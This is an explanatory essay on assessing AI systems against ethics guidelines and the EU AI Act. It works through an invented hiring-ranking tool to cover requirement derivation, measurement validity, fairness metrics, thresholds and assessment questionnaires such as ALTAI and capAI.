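# Assessing, Repairing and Designing AI Systems to Meet Ethical Guidelines

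## What AI ethics guidelines ask for and what they leave out

An AI ethics guideline is a document in which a government, company or professional body sets out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most guidelines are voluntary. A typical one centers on a list of principles, which are broad ethical demands such as that AI should be fair, safe and transparent. Guidelines multiplied in the second half of the 2010s, as people began using software to help make decisions about loans, jobs, medical treatment and policing.

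One of the best-known sets of AI ethics guidelines is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI that the European Commission appointed. The group, which had 52 members, published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019. It named seven "key requirements" that an AI system should meet to be considered trustworthy.

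### Seven requirements and a hiring tool

The seven are easier to judge against a particular product, so here is an invented one. A supermarket chain receives 10,000 job applications a year, and its recruiters have time to read only 2,000 properly. The chain buys a tool that ranks the applications. To make the tool, a software supplier took 40,000 of the chain's old applications, with a record of which applicants the recruiters had invited to interview, and had a computer find the patterns that separate the invited applicants from the rest.

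The old applications and the record of invitations are the training data. The process produces a model, a mathematical function that takes in a new application and outputs a score from 0 to 100. The system is the model plus everything that turns a score into a consequence for somebody: the software that sorts the applications, the rule that recruiters start at the top and stop after 2,000, and the recruiters themselves. Deployment is when the chain starts using the system on real applicants. The same terms apply to a chatbot, where the training data is an enormous body of text and the model's output is more text.

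Most ethical demands concern the whole system, which is easy to forget when engineers measure only the model. A model that badly misjudges some applicants does little damage if the recruiters read all 10,000 applications, but if they stop at 2,000, it can shut out thousands of people whose applications no human opens.

Here are the seven requirements, each with a question that the ranking tool raises.

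| Requirement | What the expert group asks for | A question left open for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and humans keep proper control of the system | Do recruiters oversee the tool if they never see the bottom 8,000? |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan | How accurate, and accurate at predicting what? |
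| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data, check its quality and limit access to it | May the supplier train on applications from people who never expected that use? |
| Transparency | People know they are dealing with AI, know its limits and get an explanation suited to them | Does a rejected applicant get her score, the reasons for it, or just a notice that software ranked her? |
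| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, works for people with disabilities and involves those it affects | How big a gap between women's and men's chances is unfair? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits all people, including future generations, and is sustainable | What would even count as evidence here? |
| Accountability | Somebody is responsible for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can get redress | Is that somebody the supplier or the supermarket? |

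The supplier would need an answer to each of these questions before it could honestly claim that its tool meets the guidelines, and none of the answers are in the seven headings. In engineering, a requirement states what a given system must do or have, specifically enough for someone to check. By that standard the seven headings are principles rather than requirements, and the EU's legislators later called them principles too.

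The seven requirements could also have been divided differently. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had ten headings. The final version merged eight of them into four (privacy joined data governance, for instance, and robustness joined safety), kept transparency and accountability as they were, and added societal and environmental well-being. A company that had organised its compliance work around the December draft would have had to reorganise it in April, though little of the substance had changed.

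The expert group did anticipate this problem. Its members wrote in the draft that they did not want to produce one more list of values, and they planned the document in three layers: fundamental rights, the requirements, and a list of assessment questions. The final version of those questions, a checklist for developers to assess their own systems, followed in July 2020. The group also warned in the draft that no such list will ever be exhaustive and that trustworthy AI is not a matter of ticking boxes. That's true, but it doesn't help a supplier determine whether the tool passes.

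### How far the guidelines agree

The guidelines lack detail, but their lists of principles overlap enough that detail could be added to a shared set. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, recorded the principles in 84 documents on AI ethics, including the EU guidelines. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in 6.

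These counts are generous. The researchers grouped bias, diversity, accessibility, the sharing of benefits, the right to redress and several other ideas under "justice and fairness". A guideline that calls for more varied training data and one that calls for a right of appeal therefore each add one to the 68, even though a company could do either and ignore the other. The count shows that most issuers used at least one term from this group.

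Jobin and colleagues also read the documents closely and found that the issuers differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they bind and how to carry them out. On transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose the uses of data, the limitations of the system or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector was the main advocate of technical solutions. Few issuers defined responsibility, and those that named a responsible party chose developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry".

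The principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of larger and more diverse datasets, which some guidelines recommend to counter bias but which are hard to reconcile with giving people control over their own data. The ranking tool's supplier would face this problem immediately. To find out whether the tool puts applicants from ethnic minorities at a disadvantage, the supplier needs to know which applicants belong to one, information that a privacy officer would rather not collect. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had noticed the same tension in its draft. It advised documenting and communicating such trade-offs but gave no rule for settling them.

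The survey stops in April 2019, its search probably favoured documents in English, and it contains no guideline issued independently by an African or South American country. A newer and wider collection might change the counts, but it seems unlikely to show more agreement on what the words mean, since more countries and more kinds of issuer would, if anything, add more interpretations.

### What a method would have to deliver

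Following an ethics guideline involves three tasks. Assessment is finding out whether a system meets the guideline's requirements. Repair is changing a system, its data or the way people use it so that it meets a requirement it failed. Design for compliance is building a system so that it meets the requirements from the start and its makers can show that it does.

For each job, a usable method needs a procedure, a pass mark and evidence that the procedure works. Suppose the supplier wants to assess the ranking tool for fairness between women and men. The procedure would specify which applications to run through the tool and what to compare. The pass mark would set how far apart the results for women and men can be before the tool fails. The evidence would have to show that, once employers use them, tools that pass the test treat applicants better than tools that fail it. The supplier needs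 the pass mark to judge whether a measured gap is acceptable, and the evidence to give others good reason to trust that judgment.

Repairing a system requires checking it against more requirements than assessing it does, because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. The supplier might narrow the gap between women and men by deleting names and other hints of sex from the applications, but this could make the scores less accurate or create a gap between younger and older applicants. A repair method that checks only the requirement that failed would miss these new problems.

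The hard part of design is getting evidence that a method works. Ideally, a study would compare teams that followed the method with similar teams that did not, on products that have been in use long enough for harm to appear, but few companies would volunteer for this.

### The comparison with medicine

Medicine is one field where a short list of principles does seem to guide practice. Medical ethics has long used four: do good, do no harm, respect the patient's autonomy and be just. The lists for AI are similar, and the resemblance gave them credibility. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that they had not earned this credibility, because principles work in medicine only with supporting conditions that AI development mostly lacks.

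A doctor and a patient share the aim of making the patient better, and the law supports this with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the other person's interests first. The supplier of the ranking tool owes its fiduciary duty to its shareholders, and its customer is the supermarket. The applicant has the most to lose but is neither a shareholder nor the customer. Mittelstadt argues that under these conditions people bargain over what a principle means, whereas doctors would try to work it out together.

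Doctors also share a long professional history, much of it involving disasters. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has revised it since. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and in the United States the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects. AI developers come from many disciplines with no such common history, and they may never see how their choices affected people. For example, nobody tells the supplier of a hiring tool about an excellent applicant whom the tool ranked too low to be considered.

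A doctor who behaves badly can lose her licence or be sued for malpractice. The ACM and the IEEE, the two big professional associations in computing, can expel a member, but in most countries that person can keep working as before.

Mittelstadt's argument about methods bears most directly on assessment, repair and design. Doctors seldom reason directly from principles such as "beneficence" when treating patients. They follow hospital policies, ethics committee rulings and precedents from similar cases, which turn the principles into something a person can act on. Mittelstadt describes this work as a descent from principles to mid-level norms and then to low-level requirements. Each step requires a value judgement that the level above does not settle, and each judgement needs its own justification. Everyone may agree that the ranking tool should be fair, and even that it should not disadvantage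 women, but that agreement does not support one test of disadvantage over another. The hard part of ethics is, in his phrase, "kicked down the road like the proverbial can", and the developers have to choose the test.

He accepts that methods existed in 2019. Researchers had worked for decades on value-sensitive design, a family of techniques for bringing affected people and their values into the development of technology. But he objects that they had tried it mostly in universities, where they didn't have to ship products, and that it shapes the development process without showing how far the finished product reflects those values. *AI and Ethics: Operationalising Responsible AI* (2021) repeats much of his diagnosis but makes nearly the opposite complaint, that too much effort had gone into properties of the product that engineers can guarantee mathematically, and too little into the development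 process and into evidence that different audiences can use. Both complaints can be right. A supplier can hold workshops with jobseekers for months and still not know whether its tool is fair, and it can also prove a theorem about the tool's scores that has no bearing on anything an applicant would recognise as fairness.

The comparison makes medicine look slightly better than it is, and Mittelstadt concedes that principles have not been an unqualified success there either. When he calls medicine's methods proven, the proof he describes is mostly long use, with institutions applying, studying and revising the codes over generations. That is weaker evidence than a doctor would expect for a new drug, but much more than AI had. The main claim, that agreement on principles does not produce agreement on the requirements people derive from them, does not depend on the comparison with medicine.

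### From principles to legal duties

Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach could count as a success if regulation emerged that set clear duties towards the people whom AI affects. The EU AI Act of 2024 partly meets this condition. It imposes its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. *Annex III* lists the uses that qualify, including systems meant to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. On its help site for the law, the European Commission describes a tool very like the invented one, which scores and ranks candidates for recruiters. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters remain free to overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision, but exempts software that only schedules the interviews.

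In Recital 27 of the EU AI Act's preamble, legislators restated the expert group's seven headings as "non-binding ethical principles" and asked developers to translate them into the design of AI models "when possible". The binding part of the Act covers many of the same topics. According to Recital 66, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the requirements for high-risk systems concern risk management, the quality and relevance of data, documentation and record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. Four of the seven headings are easy to recognise in that list, but fairness and environmental well-being have no entries of their own.

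The Act makes the lack of a method more serious. A supplier could sign a vague guideline and carry on as before without consequence. Under the Act, it must be able to show that its data are good enough and that human oversight of its tool is real, so it needs an accepted way to check both. The legislators seem to have recognised this difficulty, and have postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that this is partly so that companies have technical standards to follow before the duties bind them.

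## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

The supplier of the ranking tool has until December 2027 to decide what "fair" and "robust" mean for its product. There is no single agreed recipe for this, but engineers, ethicists and social scientists have worked out most of the steps:

1. Describe the system, its use and the people it affects.
2. Break the principle down into norms for that use, and the norms into requirements.
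3. Choose a measure for each requirement, meaning a number or observation that helps to show whether the system meets it.
4. Check the measure's validity, the degree to which it captures what its users think it captures.
5. Set a threshold, the value at which the system passes or fails.
6. Name who must supply the evidence.

A supplier that runs the tests before setting the threshold can easily fool itself, because it will probably choose a threshold that its tool meets.

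### From a value to a requirement

The later answers depend on the description written in the first step. If the supermarket chain used the ranking tool's model to choose which staff to dismiss, the model would need different requirements, even if its code stayed the same. The description also has to cover people who never use the system. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. The recruiters are direct stakeholders, while the applicants, who never see the tool, are indirect ones, so a team that interviews only users will miss the applicants.

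For the second step, Van de Poel uses a values hierarchy with three levels: values, norms and design requirements. One branch for the ranking tool might start with the value of privacy. A norm under it could be that the supplier uses applications only in ways the applicants would expect, and a requirement under that norm could be that the supplier deletes each application from its training data after 24 months. An engineer can also work up the hierarchy from an existing feature by asking what it is for.

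Someone has to decide what a value means before anyone can specify it. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the supplier should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, applicants should choose what to share and be able to change their minds, which requires a database that tracks their choices. A consent box would help with control but do little for secrecy. The third conception, contextual integrity, holds that information should flow only where the norms of its original setting allow, as when a patient tells a doctor something that she would not tell her employer. Under this conception, the supermarket may read an application to fill the job, but it is doubtful whether the supplier may use it to build a product for other chains.

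*From Principles to Practice* (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2020) sets out a more detailed version, the VCIO model, which has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A criterion defines when a value is fulfilled, an indicator is a question that helps check the criterion, and the observables are graded answers to that question. For transparency, for example, one criterion is disclosure of where the data came from, and one indicator is whether anyone has documented that origin. The answers range from comprehensive logging with version control, the best grade, to no logging. The grades contribute to a label like the energy label on a fridge.

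Like Mittelstadt, the model's designers insist that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. In an example they borrow, everyone wants a lake to have good water quality, and phosphate is an obvious thing to measure, but people who drink from the lake want less phosphate than people who fish in it. Measuring phosphate more precisely won't settle which group should get its way.

This limits how much of the work a supplier can copy from others. *Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) added a level of principles to the model and tried it on a robot that scouts radiological hazards and on a face-swapping system. The paper argues that developers must adapt the indicators to each use, even when they have a blueprint.

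### Checking that a measure is valid

The ranking tool already contains a measure of suitability, although its makers may not think of it as one. The supermarket wants suitable employees, but nobody can observe suitability in an application, so the tool uses recruiters' past invitations as a proxy.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call an abstraction like suitability a construct, which must be inferred from things people can observe. They argue that many of the harms studied in fairness research come from mismatches between a construct and the measure that stands in for it. For example, some American programmes that give extra care to patients with complex health problems were meant for those with the greatest needs, but the models used to select patients predicted who would have the greatest costs. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable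 needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, that is, whether it gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Then they divide validity into seven aspects. Here is how each might apply to using past invitations as a measure of suitability.

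| Aspect of validity | What it means | A check for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | Do store managers find the top 20 applicants sensible? |
| Content | The measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | What matters in a shop job that a recruiter can't see on paper? |
| Convergent | It agrees with measures already known to be valid | Do high scorers also do well in a structured work trial? |
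| Discriminant | It does not pick up some other construct | Do scores follow postcode, or career breaks for childcare? |
| Predictive | It predicts related facts that nobody used to build it | Do hires with higher scores stay longer? |
| Hypothesis | It supports what people already know about the construct | Do applicants with shop experience tend to score higher? |
| Consequential | The effects of using it are acceptable | Do some groups stop applying? |

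The convergent check is easy to misuse. If the supplier compares its tool with a rival trained on the same sort of invitations, the two will probably agree, but their agreement will be very weak evidence that the tool is valid. The predictive check covers only the people the chain hired, because the chain never learns how those it rejected would have done. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a supplier should report what it found on each aspect instead of calling the measure "validated".

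The same questions apply to measures of ethics itself. In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) propose scoring a system's trustworthiness with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. They apply it to a network of ethical requirements and their components to try to make self-assessment less subjective. The calculation is objective, but people still have to choose what the network includes and how its parts are linked. It would be good to know that the score predicts something outside the network, such as complaints, before a buyer relies on it.

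### Robustness

Computer scientists have an exact definition of robustness. Write *x* for an input, *f(x)* for the model's output and *d* for a distance between two inputs. The model is robust at *x* if

*f(x′) = f(x)* for every *x′* with *d(x, x′) ≤ ε*

where ε (epsilon) is a small number that the tester chooses. In words, the output stays the same for every input within distance ε of the original.

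This suits image recognition, where the output is a label such as "stop sign" and the distance can be the largest change to any pixel. It needs some adjustment for the ranking tool, because a fall in score from 71 to 70.9 harms nobody unless it crosses the cut-off. The supplier might therefore require only that an application stays on the same side of the cut-off. The distance is harder to define. Counting changed characters is simple, but "I have a driving licence" and "I have no driving licence" differ by two characters and should get different scores for a delivery job. The same application in a new layout may differ by hundreds of characters and should get the same score.

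The word "every" is also a problem. An application of 2,000 letters has about 20 trillion variants with exactly three letters replaced, and nobody can run them all. For some models, mostly small ones, engineers can prove the property mathematically. Otherwise they search for the worst variants or test a sample. COMPL-AI, a set of tests for language models, samples reworded questions. A requirement the supplier could test might be that no more than 1% of variants cross the cut-off when the supplier makes 50 variants of each of 1,000 real applications, using typos, synonyms or a new layout.

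A tool that gives everybody a score of 50 passes that test but is useless. The definition of robustness also covers only small changes to single inputs, not changes in the applicant pool. Suppose the chain opens shops in a region where many applicants went to school abroad, or applicants start to write their letters with a chatbot. The scores may stop tracking suitability even if each one remains as stable as before under small edits. To catch this, the supplier needs a second requirement with a different measure. One option is the miss rate, the share of suitable applicants whom the tool leaves out of the top 2,000, checked every few months on recent applications.

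### Transparency

For the ranking tool, transparency covers documentation, explanation and disclosure, and a test of one reveals little about the other two.

Documentation is what the supplier writes down about the tool for customers, auditors and its own future staff. A fair test is whether an engineer who did not work on the tool can tell from the documentation where the 40,000 old applications came from and which groups appear in few of them.

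An explanation gives the reasons for a particular score, and it can fail by being false or incomprehensible. Testers can check whether it is true by changing the stated reason and rescoring the application. If the tool attributes a low score to an applicant's lack of weekend availability, the score should rise when her application is changed to say she can work weekends. To check whether people understand the explanation, testers can show it to people like the applicants and ask what they would do differently next time. Bertelsmann Stiftung reserves its top grade on this point for explanations that developers have tested with their target groups.

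If the supplier has a chatbot grade the explanations to save money, it could check whether the chatbot gives the same explanation the same grade twice, and whether its grades match what real applicants understood. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, and these checks would apply it on a small scale.

Disclosure is telling people that the tool exists and what it does to them. The supermarket can test it by sending in dummy applications and reading the replies. The VCIO grades for disclosure depend on who can get the information: everyone, the people directly affected, only intermediaries such as regulators and courts, or nobody. An excellent technical file is documentation, but it doesn't count as disclosure if it is kept locked away. Telling applicants by email that "software helped us assess your application" does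 count, even though it doesn't explain how the software assessed them.

### Accountability

Testing a model cannot show whether its use is accountable, because accountability depends on the organisations around it. Two supermarket chains could run identical copies of the model, and only one of them could be accountable. In practice, the principle of accountability becomes a set of requirements for logs, named roles and routes of appeal.

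The logs should record each application's score, the version of the model that produced it and what the recruiter did next. The first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard, deals with logging. A practical test is to pick 20 rejections from last year and ask the chain to reconstruct how each one happened.

Named roles are people with the authority to act, such as a manager who can switch the tool off. In the VCIO model, a clearly defined contract between the institutions involved earns the top grade, an oral agreement earns much less, and no agreement earns the bottom grade. For appeals, the model has an indicator on whether there is an ombudsperson, an independent official who handles complaints. An organisation earns the top grade if it has set up such an office and publicly announced it. This is a weakness, because an organisation whose ombudsperson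 has never changed a decision would earn the same grade as one whose ombudsperson has changed many. A better test would be to file appeals designed to be well-founded and measure how many succeed and how quickly.

The sixth step is to name who supplies the evidence. The supplier knows how it trained the model, and the supermarket knows whom it invited and hired. Neither can show alone that the tool works, so their contract has to state what evidence each must provide and to whom. Companies often seem to get this wrong. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described having to trust other companies' compliance blindly. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, so these counts can't be generalized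 to the industry, but the complaint is plausible.

### Fairness

Most statistical measures of fairness come from one table of counts. Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 men apply (all numbers in this example are invented). For a trial, a panel of experienced recruiters reads all 10,000 applications without seeing the scores and decides who is suitable.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, in the top 2,000 | 600 | 900 |
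| Suitable, left out | 400 | 600 |
| Unsuitable, in the top 2,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Unsuitable, left out | 3,800 | 3,200 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A "positive" is an applicant whom the tool puts in the top 2,000, and a false positive is one who is not suitable. The base rate is the share of a group that is suitable. If the panel is right, it is 20% for women and 30% for men.

| Measure | Calculation | Women | Men |
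|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Everyone in the top 2,000 ÷ all applicants | 16% | 24% |
| False positive rate | Unsuitable in the top 2,000 ÷ all unsuitable | 5% | 8.6% |
| False positive share | Unsuitable in the top 2,000 ÷ all applicants | 4% | 6% |
| False discovery rate | Unsuitable in the top 2,000 ÷ everyone in the top 2,000 | 25% | 25% |
| Miss rate | Suitable but left out ÷ all suitable | 40% | 40% |

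A suitable woman is as likely to reach a recruiter as a suitable man, and women and men in the top 2,000 are equally likely to be suitable. But women overall are only two-thirds as likely as men to reach a recruiter. The supplier can cite the last two rows of the table to argue that the tool is fair, while a rejected woman's lawyer can cite the first to argue that it isn't.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a real dispute with this structure over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, and researchers have since proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different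 rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, and that the mathematics obscured this for the people with most at stake.

One of the VCIO model's top grades for justice requires both equal selection rates ("demographic parity") and equal error rates ("equality of odds"). No useful classifier can achieve both when base rates differ between groups.

The harm is a reasonable guide to which measure to use. In fraud detection, a false positive is an innocent person under investigation, so false positives deserve most of the attention. In hiring, a false positive wastes ten minutes of a recruiter's time, while a miss can deprive a suitable candidate of a job, so the miss rate is more important. But the miss rate is accurate only if the panel judges correctly who is suitable. If the panel shares the old recruiters' prejudices, the gap between 20% and 30% may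 itself be the bias that the supplier is looking for, and the equal miss rates will hide it. The selection rate does not depend on the panel, which is a good reason to report it too.

Cost also affects the choice of measure. Recruiters read the top 2,000 applications anyway, and their verdicts are enough to calculate the selection rate, the false positive share and the false discovery rate. Calculating the false positive rate and the miss rate also requires someone to read the applications that the tool rejected, or at least a random sample of them. A supplier can avoid unfavourable results by not paying for this extra reading.

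### Where thresholds come from

Setting thresholds is the hardest step, because neither the EU AI Act nor the draft standard on risk supplies the numbers. Article 15 of the Act, as quoted by AEQUITAS, a European research project on fair AI, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. The Act puts no figure on "appropriate", as the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded notes in *What Article 15 actually asks for*. Instead, Article 9(8) requires providers to test against measures and thresholds that they have defined in advance. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard meant to support the Act, would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

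There is a decent reason for this, since no single number could suit both a hiring tool and a tool that reads X-rays. But it means that the company with the most to gain from a low threshold sets the threshold, at least until a regulator objects. The company can draw on four sources to set it.

The most natural baseline is the existing human process, but it can make the tool look much better on one measure and worse on another. Suppose the recruiters used to read 2,000 applications at random. A suitable applicant of either sex then had a 20% chance of reaching them, while a suitable woman has a 60% chance with the tool. But random reading also gave women and men equal selection rates, and the tool does not. Often nobody measured the old process, and if it was discriminatory, matching it is a poor goal.

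A second source for the threshold is the state of the art, which CEN-CENELEC defines as what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice. This need not include the latest research. Such a threshold is achievable, and it rises as the technology improves. But if every hiring tool on the market is bad, a typical one still passes. Setting the threshold also requires published figures for comparison. According to a recital of the Act in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, providers should declare the expected level of their performance metrics in the instructions for use, which would help if they all chose the same metrics.

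Legal conventions have the advantage that everybody knows them beforehand. The best known is the American four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The invented tool, with a ratio of 67%, would fail it. But few such conventions exist. For example, there is no comparable figure for how many applicants must understand an explanation.

The last source is the size of the harm. CEN-CENELEC treats risk as the probability of harm together with its severity, and EU AI Regulation Decoded suggests a chain of reasoning that fits this well. It runs from the purpose of the system to a foreseeable harm, the type of error that causes it, the measure of that error and finally the threshold. For the ranking tool, the error is a miss, and the tool misses 1,000 suitable people a year. Somebody still has to judge how bad it is to lose a chance at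 a supermarket job, and the answer may differ for an applicant who has been out of work for two years.

Of the four, only the size of the harm connects the threshold to the reason for having a requirement, so it should probably come first. The others work better as checks on the result. Using a tool that does worse than the process it replaces needs a very strong justification. A threshold that no existing tool can meet amounts to a ban, which may be right, but whoever sets the threshold should intend that effect.

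A threshold also needs a sample size. If a tester finds a 40% miss rate among only 50 suitable women, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 54%. A requirement that the miss rate stay under 45% therefore means little without a rule for how sure the tester has to be.

*Towards Trusted AI* (Wirth, Maftei and colleagues, 2024) points out that thresholds help a team choose among remedies, as well as decide whether a system passes, because the team needs to know how large an improvement it is looking for. However, 11 of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed complained of a lack of AI-specific standards, and a supplier in 2026 will mostly have to justify its own thresholds.

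### When requirements conflict

A system may be able to meet each of its requirements separately but not all of them together. For example, robustness can conflict with accuracy. If the supplier trains the tool to ignore any two-character edit, the tool will also ignore the difference between "a driving licence" and "no driving licence".

Van de Poel lists four ways to handle conflicts between values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total, or set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can also specify one of the values differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. In the driving licence case, specifying a value differently resolves most of the conflict, with the new requirement being that the tool should ignore edits that don't change the meaning. Minimums are more realistic for privacy and fairness,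 because it is hard to say how much privacy a percentage point of fairness is worth.

Privacy and fairness collide when the supplier wants to test for ethnic bias. Ethnic origin is one of the special categories of personal data, which EU law protects most strictly (sex and age are not). Legislators have now written a compromise into law, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

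- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use and protects the data with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
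- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

These protections are sensible, but they can make testing harder. On a plain reading, the fourth would stop the supplier from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might be the best person to run the test. Under the fifth, a supplier that wants to repeat the test next year may have to collect the data again. The regulation extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as the supermarket, but does not require them to look for bias.

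Proposals differ on who should settle the conflicts that legislators haven't. In the FairBridge method from AEQUITAS, "business users" make the decisions about a system and technical users carry them out. This stops a programmer from settling a question of justice by accepting a default setting, but the decision stays inside the company. Bertelsmann Stiftung would have regulators rank the values for each kind of use, for instance by negotiating with everyone affected, while users could demand more than the minimum. Van de Poel warns that negotiation tends to favour the powerful. Rejected applicants would be at a disadvantage because they have no trade association to represent them. The best arrangement is probably for public authorities to set the minimums, and for named managers at the supplier and the chain to decide anything above them, in writing, after hearing from applicants.

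### The objection that ethics cannot be reduced to numbers

Some critics would reject most of this procedure. They say fairness is a contested idea with a long history, and a company that reduces it to a ratio is no longer addressing fairness. Jacobs and Wallach accept a good part of this argument. Measures that compare groups cover only a single system, so they leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers mean by justice, including whether the procedure was just and whether it does anything about past wrongs. Certifying a system as "fair" may also lead people to stop asking whether it is.

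The usual reply is that a company without a stated measure still has an unstated one. The supermarket has to choose 2,000 applications somehow, and if it uses a tool trained on past invitations, merit becomes whatever earlier recruiters liked. A written measure can still be wrong, but applicants and regulators can see what it is and challenge it. Jacobs and Wallach ask people to state which understanding of fairness they are measuring, without requiring everyone to agree on one first.

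The reply is convincing for systems that somebody is going to use anyway, but it doesn't show that every principle needs a number, or that a measurable system is acceptable. Watching a few hearings is a better check on an applicant's right to a hearing than counting them. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people should not use a measurement, however reliable, where doing so would compromise values they want to uphold.

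## Assessing a system with questionnaires and expert panels

Once the supplier of the ranking tool has written its requirements, someone has to check whether the tool meets them. Running applications through the tool can reveal its miss rate, but not whether recruiters feel free to overrule the ranking or whether anybody reads the complaints. For these questions, assessors mostly rely on questionnaires that people at the company fill in and on panels of experts who study one system together.

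### ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published by the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2020, is probably the best-known questionnaire. It breaks the seven headings of the group's earlier guidelines into questions, many of them yes-or-no. The group revised the list after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies.

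The group recommends that a mixed team fill in the questionnaire, such as developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. The team needs access to the system's documentation and to the people responsible for it. The team may skip questions that don't apply and add its own. Before starting, it should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a separate check on whether the system could infringe rights such as non-discrimination or free expression.

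Here are three of the questions, reworded slightly, with answers that the supplier of the ranking tool might give.

| ALTAI question | A possible answer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Are there procedures to stop users over-relying on the system? | Yes, the manual tells recruiters to use their own judgement | How often recruiters turn down applicants the tool ranked near the top |
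| Have the people overseeing the system had specific training in oversight? | Yes, they all watched a 20-minute video | Whether they notice errors that a tester plants in the ranking |
| Have you defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each use? | Yes, in a spreadsheet | The threshold for the miss rate, and the date when the supplier set it |

Every answer in the middle column could be true at a company whose recruiters follow the ranking blindly. A team can complete ALTAI without producing anything in the right-hand column, and ALTAI has no failing score. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports critics' objections that ALTAI has no assessment criterion and leaves businesses to assess themselves. The High-Level Expert Group on AI states in its disclaimer that its members do not guarantee that a system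 assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

### A trial on an emergency brake

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues tried the list (ALTAI) on SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when its radar and camera detect a pedestrian. Two of the eight researchers drafted the answers, two more refined them with ethics in mind, and four from industry checked the result.

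They found most of the list applicable. They skipped the questions about users becoming attached to the system, because users don't form social relationships with a brake. They also concluded that a parts supplier can't on its own answer the questions about society and the environment. The supplier of the ranking tool would have similar trouble working out the effects on a town where every large employer uses the same ranking.

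The exercise did produce some design decisions, such as telling the driver, perhaps with a dashboard light, when the car is outside the conditions the brake was designed for. Some answers also depended on the version. The first full release would not store camera images and radar data, but planned later versions would, so that engineers could investigate a wrong decision. A completed questionnaire therefore describes one version of a product, and someone has to revisit it when the product changes.

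Borg and colleagues recommended less repetitive versions of ALTAI, tailored to different industries and stages of development. They were assessing their own prototype for a fictional company, so nobody stood to lose money from an unfavourable answer. A supplier three weeks from a launch might be tempted to mark more of the questions as inapplicable.

### Questionnaires that ask for evidence

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg, Taddeo and colleagues, 2022) is a procedure designed to prevent unsupported answers when companies assess their own high-risk systems. It is based on the draft AI Act. Its core is an internal review protocol with 40 items covering a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. Each item specifies who answers it (the senior manager responsible for AI, the product owner, the project manager or the data scientist) and what supporting information to attach.

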